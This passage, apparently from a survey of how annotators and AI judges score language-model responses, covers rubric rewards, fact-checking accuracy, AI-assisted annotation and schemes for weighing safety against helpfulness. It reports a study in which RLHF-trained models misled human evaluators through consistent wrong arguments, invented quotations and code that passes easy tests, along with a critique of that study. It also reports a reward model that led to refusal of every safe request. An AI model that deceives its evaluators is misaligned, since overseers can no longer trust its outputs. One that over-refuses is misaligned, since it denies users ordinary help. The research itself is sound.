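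Mehta and colleagues got good results using the fraction of rubric items met as the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, on about 900 prompts with expert rubrics, and its AdvancedIF score rose from 28.2% to 36.6%, even though AdvancedIF uses the all-or-nothing rule. This was a single training run with a different model and different data, so it doesn't settle which reward is better. The best choice may depend on how often the policy succeeds. If it almost never meets all 30 items on a checklist, an all-or-nothing reward is nearly always 0, so the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. The fraction is still higher for a response that meets 28 items than for one that meets 15.

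The remaining RIFL comparisons rely on examples. In one, the user asks for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with only five exclamation points. The policy trained with an untuned verifier wrote an invitation, began counting its exclamation points, and then printed one revised version after another. The policy trained with the tuned verifier stopped after one invitation, but that invitation has ten exclamation points, an error that a few lines of code would have caught. It also capitalises "dragons" in the first paragraph, which the user had exempted from the capitals rule.

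In another example, the researchers removed the two extra items and asked for jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy added notes on how each joke met the requirements and then repeated the whole set. *LIFT* notes that Meta has not released the generator, the verifier or the training code, so outside researchers can't easily check how general these effects are.

### Unclear, contradictory and mistaken instructions

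The kindergarten prompt contains an ambiguous instruction. The teacher wants at most five jokes, which "should explicitly mention the numbers 1-10". This could mean that the jokes must together cover all ten numbers, or that each joke should use some number in that range. Five jokes that mention only 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 fail on the first reading but pass on the second. Splitting the prompt into rubric items doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because whoever writes the item has to choose a reading.

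Annotators usually can't ask users what they wanted. *HELM Instruct*, a 2024 test by Zhang, Mai and colleagues, compares two answers to a question about removing the smell from gym shoes. One offers a couple of quick suggestions, and the other gives a long list of methods with explanations. Either could be better, depending on whether the user wanted a quick fix or a thorough guide, and annotators can't tell which from the question.

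Annotators seem to agree less when a request is more open-ended. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected four judgments on each of 1,752 pairs of responses and measured how often one annotator matched the most common choice of the other three. The rate was 73.8% for extracting information from a text, 62.6% for brainstorming and 59.5% for open questions. Lyu and colleagues think people weigh content, detail and tone differently in open-ended answers. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect the annotators' own tastes rather than their guesses about the user.

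To reduce such guesswork, Mehta and colleagues had rubric writers read several responses and restate what the user wanted, and why, before writing any items. The writers then graded a response by hand and checked that the AI judge agreed. They also edited the response to change the correct verdict and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One item for a poem, "avoid alliteration", failed because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. The item's writer fixed it by defining alliteration as repeated stressed consonant sounds at the start of words.

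Some instructions contradict each other, such as a request for an explanation of at most 80 words that includes a 100-word introduction. No response can satisfy both, so under the all-or-nothing rule every response gets 0 and the policy learns nothing. Under the fraction rule, obeying either instruction earns the same credit, even if one matters far more to the user. The rubric's author has to decide which instruction takes priority, or reward a response that points out the conflict. When a user changes their mind during a conversation, the newer instruction normally replaces the older one. A conflict between a user and a system prompt is harder to resolve, because the company running the chatbot may not want users to override its rules.

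Some instructions are based on a false assumption. Suppose the user had asked how the sea makes the sky blue. A literal checklist would include the item "explains how the sea makes the sky blue", and Response B would meet it. A better item would require the response to correct the mistake and give the real cause. (Harmful instructions shouldn't simply be followed either, but for safety reasons.) An annotator has to know or look up why the sky is blue to write or apply the better item.

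## How is accuracy judged, and what do annotators miss?

An annotator can look up why the sky is blue in a minute or two, but a long response can contain dozens of claims to check. Scoring forms also use words such as "accuracy" and "correctness" for several qualities that annotators have to check in different ways.

### Truth, faithfulness, completeness and false premises

Faithfulness to a supplied text and factual accuracy are separate criteria. For example, a user might ask for a one-sentence summary of a paragraph claiming that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. "The sky takes its colour from the sea" summarises the paragraph well, but it is false. An annotator checks faithfulness by comparing the response with the paragraph, and accuracy by consulting other sources.

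Some forms ask separately about faithfulness to the request and factual accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked annotators whether a response misrepresented information from the user's request, and separately whether it was factually wrong, regardless of what the request said. The summary about the sea would pass on the first question and fail on the second.

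A response can be incomplete even if everything in it is true. For example, a response about a painkiller could give the correct single dose but omit the daily maximum, and that omission could hurt someone.

A response can also leave a false premise uncorrected. For example, a user might ask how the sea makes the sky blue and get only true sentences about how water reflects light. An annotator who checks one sentence at a time can miss both this fault and omissions, because no single sentence is wrong.

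### How annotators check a claim

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) took 1,918 sentences from responses that Gemini had given to real users. They recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and asked them to check each sentence by researching it online. A sentence counted as accurate only if every factual claim in it was accurate.

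One example claims that strawberries are a source of vitamin C and that they supply a significant part of the recommended daily amount. The first claim is easy to confirm. To check the second, someone has to find out how much vitamin C an adult needs (40 mg a day, according to one source) and how much 100 grams of strawberries contain (58.8 mg), then compare the two.

The annotators averaged about 25 sentences an hour, or nearly two and a half minutes each. At that pace, a 15-sentence response would take more than half an hour, which annotation projects rarely allow. Hosking and colleagues told annotators to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but paid £0.60 for checking a pair of responses for ten types of error. Since median pay was more than £13 an hour, a typical annotator must have spent less than three minutes on each pair.

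Rating forms give annotators different options when they can't verify a claim. HelpSteer2's annotators could mark a correctness score as "unsure". Jain and colleagues let annotators label a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", say they couldn't confidently assess it, or skip it, but asked them to avoid the last two. In their analysis, Jain and colleagues merged "unsupported" and "disputed" with "inaccurate". If a developer did the same with training data, a true claim with no easily found source would count as an error.

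The researchers counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking. Individual annotators were correct on 75.1% of the sentences, and the majority verdict of several ordinary annotators was correct on 80.6%.

Annotators seem to find it hard to judge which of two long responses is more accurate. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, generated pairs of long factual responses and inserted errors into one response in each pair. Annotators called 18% of the pairs ties. When they chose one, they picked the response without the inserted errors 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

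Annotators can miss faithfulness errors even when they have the source text in front of them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that the human explanations in an existing dataset often left out errors. The researchers considered the task too difficult for crowdworkers and did all the new annotation themselves, but they still sometimes couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real.

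### How much a factual error costs

Hosking and colleagues tested whether overall quality scores reflect factual errors. They collected 900 texts that summarised news articles, described products or answered how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the rest. One group of annotators marked each text for ten types of error, including factual errors, refusals and repetition. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

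The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered scores too, but by much less.

This could mean that people noticed false statements and forgave them, or that they never noticed. A second experiment suggests that they missed many. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write in different styles, then collected annotations on 1,500 new responses. They also checked a sample of 300 themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two sets of annotations gave these rates of factual error:

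| Hidden instruction | Error rate found by annotators | Error rate found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Annotators reported the fewest errors in the confident responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers acknowledged that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. They also spread their 300 checks over five styles, so the differences between styles in the last column amount to fewer than ten responses. In the first experiment, they took the most common of four annotators' answers. If they did so again here, an error that only one annotator spotted would be missing from the middle column. These problems may account for part of the gap between annotators and researchers, but that gap is large in the first row and larger in the last.

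More assertive responses also got better overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), as did responses with more complex language (0.53). Neither correlation shows that a confident tone caused the higher scores. A third group of annotators rated how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a response can be persuasive because it is good.

If confidence does raise scores, training on those scores should produce more confident models. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. Cohere had used preference scores to train Command, but not RLHF. The two models differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

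### When one criterion affects another

Asking annotators to rate accuracy separately doesn't guarantee that they judge it independently of other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. These responses are irrelevant, but they should be no more likely than the model's other responses to contain false statements or contradict themselves.

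Annotators rated the mismatched response lower overall more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly marked it as less relevant and did not mark it down for repetition or formatting. But they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in it. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of a response and then let that impression influence how they judge individual criteria.

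Looking for errors can also affect the overall score. The annotators who looked for errors gave an overall score afterwards, and for almost every type of error, their scores were more closely related to the errors than the other group's were. Asking about factual errors before asking for an overall score may therefore make accuracy count for more in that score.

HelpSteer2's ratings seem to contradict the finding that factual errors have little effect on overall scores. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943 in that dataset, up from 0.853 in the earlier HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more to helpfulness once nearly all responses are coherent.

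The same annotators scored helpfulness and correctness, so a general impression of the response could also have influenced both. This can't fully explain the correlation, because they scored coherence too, and its correlation with helpfulness was only 0.498, although that figure is limited by most responses scoring near the top for coherence. A general impression may affect correctness more than coherence, since an annotator can see whether a paragraph is clear but may have to guess whether it is true.

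HelpSteer2's definition of correctness includes completeness, which probably also contributes to the correlation between correctness and helpfulness. A response that omits half of what the user requested loses points for correctness and is less helpful, even if it contains no false statement. Wang and colleagues did not publish separate scores for truth and completeness, so it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from such cases.

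Neither explanation accounts well for the rise in correlation from 0.853 to 0.943, because the HelpSteer2 guidelines are based mainly on the earlier ones. Better responses might explain it, as Wang and colleagues propose, but so might changes in how the ratings were collected. HelpSteer had one annotator per response, while HelpSteer2 had at least three and kept the three sets of ratings that agreed best. Combining ratings cancels out some random error, which tends to raise correlations. Helpfulness scores were also more spread out in HelpSteer2, which can have the same effect.

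HelpSteer2 and the study by Hosking and colleagues can both be right. HelpSteer2's annotators considered a response helpful when they believed it was correct and complete. Hosking and colleagues showed that such beliefs can be wrong, especially when the response sounds confident.

### Can training make errors harder to spot?

A reward model trained on these judgments may learn to reward whatever convinces annotators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a policy would then become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

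They used two small models, one for answering questions about long passages and one for writing programs. They trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few human evaluations of programs to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

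The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language Python to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers ten minutes per program, with bonuses for correct decisions. After training, people approved more of the outputs, although the share that was actually correct barely changed:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
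|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's comments help explain the change. The original question-answering model's errors were often easier to spot because it argued for one answer and then switched to the other, or cited irrelevant evidence. The trained model argued consistently for its wrong answers and backed them with convincing quotations, some invented. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people were more inclined to run a few tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

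People didn't seem to be trying less hard, since readers used their full three minutes in both cases and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read carefully in that time, so Wen and colleagues measured how people judge under severe time pressure.

A more serious objection came in December 2025, when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims.

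The critique repeated only one experiment, so it doesn't rule out the effect in general. It also doesn't change the fact that people accepted more wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues had trained. But it greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. Wen and colleagues' study is better evidence that persuasive errors can fool people under time pressure than that standard training creates those errors.

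### Giving annotators an AI's opinion

One possible remedy is to give annotators more time and help from an AI model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4.

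The list did not help participants answer more accurately. Those who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those without it and 75% for GPT-4 alone. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

After doing their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even wrong ones. This also happened in a later group who earned an extra $15 for nearly every question they got right. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Any fact that supported part of an answer could increase trust in the whole answer.

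Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also got 73% right. Two of them outscored all 106 participants in the main study, though two others did very badly. With so few people, this mainly shows that individual skill varies a lot.

In a separate experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants AI-written arguments for both possible answers before they questioned a chatbot. These participants did better on questions the chatbot had got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

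AI-written critiques of responses have had mixed results. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a 2024 model that finds bugs in code. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### Giving annotators evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared several kinds of help directly. They built an AI fact-checker that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On the full set of sentences it was right 87.7% of the time, well above the human annotators. The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences about which it was least confident, and showed different parts of its work to different groups of annotators:

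| What annotators saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% |
| Search results | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% |
| Two full analyses arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% |

Only the combination of search results and quotations gave a statistically significant improvement over no help. When the AI's verdict was correct, annotators who saw its quotations but not its verdict were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When its verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided annotators.

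Showing the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, raising accuracy to 86%. But it made annotators significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Neither warnings that the AI might be mistaken nor a bonus for accuracy prevented this, and the bonus didn't significantly raise overall accuracy.

When the researchers later returned to the same pool of annotators, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, apparently through practice. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's verdicts and confidence now lowered accuracy. An aid that helps beginners may therefore fail to help a company's experienced annotators, or make them less accurate.

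Another approach is to have AI models look for errors that people overlooked, and let people decide whether each one is real. *JuICE* (2026) used this method to find cultural and linguistic errors in responses about four countries. Two native speakers and two AI models marked each response independently, and both speakers then reviewed every error the models had suggested. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* used a similar process and had two people review 150 of the examples. They agreed on 88% of their decisions, so they were fairly consistent, but both could still have been wrong where they agreed.

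Experts can catch errors that other people lack the knowledge to notice. In August 2025, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* reported that leading models did worse than human experts on annotation tasks in three specialist domains. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence of how today's best models would compare.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

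When an AI is already more accurate than its annotators, dividing the work between them is the aid with the clearest measured benefit. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI fact-checker's verdicts except on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, which they sent to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided annotators was right 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%.

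With search results and quotations, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because the researchers had reopened the task to people who had done it before. In the later round, experienced annotators working without help brought combined accuracy to 90.3%.

This method works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The researchers also chose the cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences. Annotators never see the AI's confident mistakes. The published figures imply there were about 125 of these, so overall accuracy would have been only about 93.5% even if annotators had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly.

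## How is safety judged and weighed against helpfulness?

A correct response can still put someone in danger, and a perfectly safe one can be useless. Suppose a user with a fever asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), a common painkiller. The chatbot might give:

- a refusal, which says that it can't give medical advice and that the user should ask a doctor;
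- a bare answer, which says "4,000 mg" and nothing else;
- an answer with limits, which gives 4,000 mg as the most a healthy adult should take in 24 hours, warns that many cold and flu remedies contain the same drug, and tells people with liver disease to ask a doctor first.

The bare answer is accurate, but a user who is also taking a cold remedy could follow it and overdose. The refusal contains nothing dangerous, though it may leave the user to guess the answer.

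### Forms of safety judgment

HelpSteer2's annotators gave each response a pass or fail for safety. All three painkiller responses might pass, because annotators could not mark a small but real omission without failing the response.

A list of harm types reminds annotators of dangers they might overlook. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) used 14 categories of harm and counted a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. InstructGPT's form also had separate flags, including one for harmful advice that might apply to the bare answer.

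A severity level records how serious the harm is. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), an AI judge graded harm as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad it could be and how likely it was. Such scales are hard to define. For example, a severe but extremely unlikely harm fits both "negligible" and "high" as the paper summarizes them.

Developers can also write named rules and ask whether a response breaks each one. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) used rules such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." It also used a rule against medical advice, so an annotator would have to decide whether stating a drug's maximum dose is advice or general information.

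Finally, annotators can compare two responses and choose the safer one. The safer response may still be dangerous, so Dai and colleagues also had each response labeled as safe or unsafe.

All these methods mainly judge the text of the response, so a refusal usually gets full marks for safety, even if a user who asked about a dose then guesses and takes too much.

### What InstructGPT's annotators put first

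Ouyang and colleagues replaced their "potentially harmful" question with narrower flags, partly because annotators couldn't tell how a response would be used, since the prompts came from a site for trying out the model rather than from finished products. Toxic text is harmful in a customer-service chatbot, for example, but can be useful for training a program to detect toxicity.

The researchers also had annotators put helpfulness first in the training data, though not in the final evaluation. Putting harmlessness first in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and Ouyang and colleagues saw two difficulties with this. Some applications are riskier than others, so customers might need to adjust what the model refuses. The model might also start refusing innocuous requests (over-refusal).

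The resulting models usually followed harmful instructions. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for respectful text, but its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's when a prompt asked for toxic text.

In the final evaluation, annotators normally ranked the more truthful and harmless response higher. They were to prefer a more helpful response only if it met three conditions:

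- it was much more helpful;
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless;
- the task was not in a high-stakes area, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

If two responses were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, annotators ranked the one more likely to harm an end user lower. If they couldn't tell which was more likely to do so, they marked a tie.

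The painkiller question is medical, so the exception doesn't apply and the refusal ranks above the bare answer. An annotator producing training data would reverse that order, because helpfulness comes first there.

The answer with limits should rank first under both sets of priorities, but only if the annotator thinks it is as harmless as the refusal. An annotator who sees a slight risk in naming any dose would have to rank the refusal first if they followed the rule literally. For borderline cases, the instructions also suggest that annotators ask which response they would rather receive, and few people with a fever would choose the refusal.

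### Turning two judgments into one reward

Developers who collect separate judgments of safety and helpfulness, instead of one overall choice, can later change how they weigh the two without collecting new labels.

Anthropic partly separated safety from helpfulness in 2022. According to Glaese and colleagues, annotators talked with Anthropic's assistant and chose between two responses at each turn. In some conversations they picked the better response, and in others the worse one, to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic then trained a single reward model on all this feedback.

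For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was potentially unsafe or the response's safety score fell below a threshold. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

The simplest way to combine a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s* is a weighted average, where *w* is the weight on safety:

reward = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *s*

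Dai and colleagues set a limit on harm instead. Their annotators ranked each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they didn't have to decide which matters more. In one example, the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, and the response that complies ranks higher on helpfulness while the refusal ranks higher on harmlessness.

The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They also trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-unsafe labels. It learns to give harmful responses a cost above 0 and harmless ones a cost below 0. The goal of training is then to:

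maximise average reward, subject to average cost + *d* ≤ 0

The developer chooses *d*, and a larger value makes the limit stricter. The algorithm enforces the limit with a multiplier, *λ* (lambda), which rises while the policy is over the limit and falls when it is under. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) gives the combined training signal as:

(reward term − *λ* × cost term) / (1 + *λ*)

Ideally every response would stay within the limit, but Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they applied it to the average across responses. A policy can therefore give some harmful responses if others are safe enough to offset them. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a follow-up method, HC-RLHF, that replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee.

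Dai and colleagues applied their method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small model. Human evaluators judged the resulting model more helpful and more harmless than the original.

Another option is to make safety a threshold that a response must pass before its quality counts. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, built a softer version for the AI search feature of RedNote, a Chinese social media app. They multiply a weighted average of quality scores by a gate made from *m* essential criteria, each scored from 0 to 1:

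gate = (*s₁* × *s₂* × … × *s_m*)^(1/*m*)

If any essential score is 0, the gate is 0 and so is the reward. In practice, Wu and colleagues replace each score *s* with (*s* + *δ*)/(1 + *δ*), where *δ* (delta) is a small positive number, to keep training stable. A response that completely fails an essential criterion can therefore still get some reward. If *δ* were 0.01 and a response completely failed one of three essential criteria and fully met the others, the gate would be about 0.21. If it failed one of ten, the gate would be about 0.63, so a complete failure on safety would reduce the reward by only a little more than a third.

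The paper's introduction includes safety among the essential criteria, but its detailed list omits it, covering factual grounding, basic quality and format. The paper is therefore more useful as an example of a gate than as evidence about safety.

The table below applies these schemes to the painkiller question, using invented scores from 0 to 1. For the cost limit, cost is 0.8 minus the safety score, and the table omits the division by 1 + *λ* because it doesn't affect the order.

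| | Refusal | Bare answer | Answer with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (*h*) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Safety (*s*) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Average, 90% weight on safety | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Cost limit, *λ* = 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Cost limit, *λ* = 10 | 2.1 | −1.4 | 1.9 |
| Threshold (*h* if *s* is at least 0.8, otherwise 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
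| Product (*h* × *s*) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

The answer with limits wins under most of the schemes. The refusal wins when safety has 90% of the weight or *λ* is 10, because it has a perfect safety score and the answer with limits doesn't. Shan and Shao describe the extreme case, in which a policy maximises a safety criterion by refusing every request. With a cost limit, *λ* should fall again once the policy is well below the limit, whereas a fixed weight stays where the developer set it.

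Small doubts about good answers can therefore cause over-refusal. If the annotator had given a safety score of 1.0 to the answer with limits, that answer would tie with the refusal on safety and beat it in every other row.

The schemes also rank the two worse responses differently. The threshold puts the refusal above the bare answer, while the product puts it below.

### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind built the chatbot Sparrow in 2022 to answer questions with evidence from web searches. Glaese and colleagues trained it with 23 short rules covering harm, misinformation and basic helpfulness. They showed annotators one rule at a time and asked them to make Sparrow break it. The annotators then rated whether Sparrow had broken the rule, on a five-level scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". In a separate task, annotators picked the best of several responses.

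The researchers trained one kind of reward model on the preferences and another on the rule judgments, rescaled the scores to comparable ranges, and added them:

reward = preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting

Specific rules worked better than a general instruction not to be harmful. Annotators agreed more often about whether a response had broken them, and they were better at finding particular kinds of violation. A model that checked each rule separately was also better than a general safety classifier at identifying conversations with violations, scoring 0.85 compared with 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The general instruction was still useful, because at least 19 of the conversations that tested it revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

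People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. But training did not improve its compliance with the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical or legal advice.

Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support a response that broke a rule. To protect annotators' well-being, the researchers had also collected less data on these rules. Many of the people choosing the best response had never worked with the rules, so they may have picked responses that broke them. In the painkiller case, such a person might well choose the answer with limits even if it broke the rule on medical advice.

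To check that Sparrow was still useful, the researchers measured how often people preferred its responses to those of a model without this training. Training on preferences alone made people like the responses much more, but the model broke more rules. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and people still clearly preferred the trained model. These preference rates are only indirect evidence about over-refusal, since people can reject a response for many other reasons.

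### A model that refused every safe request

The mix of labels can cause over-refusal even if each label is reasonable. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened at OpenAI. Annotators experienced in safety work rated four responses to each prompt on a scale from 1 to 7. If the model should refuse a request, a perfect refusal got a 7, a long-winded refusal got a lower score, and a response with forbidden content got a 1.

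The first model that OpenAI trained with these ratings refused every safe request in the test set. It also got a perfect safety score.

The researchers traced the problem to the examples for safe requests. Only a third of them included a refusal as a bad response, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. As a result, the reward model learned to score an unnecessary refusal almost as high as a helpful answer, even though safety examples made up only about 1% of its training data. To fix this, they added a refusal as a poor response to every safe request and trained a second model.

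Annotators' assumptions can also affect the data. In another experiment, some annotators ranking responses about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere.

Mu and colleagues' alternative, Rule-Based Rewards, uses an AI judge to check short statements about a response, such as whether it apologises, refuses, complies or criticises the user. A written policy determines whether the request calls for a firm refusal, a gentler refusal (for someone who mentions wanting to harm themselves, for example) or an answer. It also determines which statements should be true of a good response. During reinforcement learning, the judge's findings add to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

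total reward = reward model's score + *w₁φ₁* + *w₂φ₂* + … + *w_Nφ_N*

Each *φ* (phi) is a probability from the judge, such as the probability that the response contains an apology. The researchers fitted the weights *w* so that good responses would score above flawed ones, and flawed ones above those with forbidden content. An unnecessary refusal now directly lowers the reward, however many refusals the reward model was trained on. The researchers hand-labelled only 518 responses, which they used to refine the judge's instructions.

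They compared this method with a model trained only for helpfulness and a model trained on the corrected human safety data:

| Training | Unsafe, human evaluation | Over-refusal, human evaluation | Unsafe, WildChat | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| Human safety data | 0% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

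The WildChat prompts are unsafe requests from real users. The XSTest prompts are harmless but contain alarming words. For example, one asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). An AI judge produced the last two columns by checking responses against the same kinds of statement used in training, which could favour Rule-Based Rewards. But two other automated tools also found that the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards gave unsafe responses to only 4% to 5% of the WildChat prompts.

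Rule-Based Rewards greatly reduced over-refusal compared with the human safety data, but led to a few more unsafe responses. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad those responses are. Mu and colleagues combine the two rates in an F1 score, which weights them equally. In the human evaluation, Rule-Based Rewards scored 97.1, helpfulness-only training 95.8 and the human safety data 91.7. The model with no safety training therefore scored higher than the one trained on human safety data, despite giving unsafe responses to nearly a third of the WildChat prompts.

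### Judging the answer instead of the request

Rule-Based Rewards still depended on sorting requests into those the model should answer and those it should refuse. Yuan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, argue that this is unreliable because the same request can seem innocent or malicious depending on its wording. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly.

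Their method, safe-completions, rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety policy. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5. The reward is the product from the painkiller table:

reward = *h* × *s*

The safety score *s* is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score *h* can be high for a direct answer or for a refusal that includes an explanation and a useful alternative. When the details are dangerous but the general topic isn't, the model can give a high-level answer.

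Because the two scores are multiplied, only a safety score of 0 reduces the reward to zero. A response with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety earns 0.63, more than a perfectly safe response with 0.6 for helpfulness. A response with a minor safety violation can therefore earn a higher reward than a safe one if it is sufficiently more helpful.

Yuan and colleagues first compared two models that differed only in their safety training, then compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two models that also differ in many other ways. An AI judge graded responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and scored the safe responses from 1 to 4 for helpfulness.

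In the controlled comparison, safe-completions made responses to ambiguous requests safer but left safety about the same for clearly benign or malicious ones. In the comparison of released models, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

Human reviewers then judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own idea of safety instead of OpenAI's policy:

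| Comparison | Safety training | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusals (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | Safe-completions (GPT-5 Thinking) | 90% | 56% |

The results for over-refusal are harder to interpret because Yuan and colleagues measured it through helpfulness. On the AI judge's scale, a bare refusal gets a 1, a refusal with safety information gets a 2, and one with concrete alternatives can get a 3. A model can therefore score higher by refusing more helpfully, without refusing less often. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose by more than a point on malicious requests, where refusing is often right, but only slightly on benign requests, where over-refusal would show up. The small rise may mean that the older training caused few unnecessary refusals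 of these requests, or that the new training removed only some of them.

Safe-completions also seem to make the remaining failures less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. By that standard, an assistant that refuses to give the feverish user a dose should at least tell them where to find it, such as on the packet or from a pharmacist.

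### Rubrics for models that take actions

A chatbot that can use tools might delete someone's files and then report politely that it has finished. A rubric that covers only the final message would miss the harm. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores everything an AI agent does during a task. Its yes-or-no items cover which tools the agent uses, what information it gives those tools, whether its final response is safe, and whether it helps the user.

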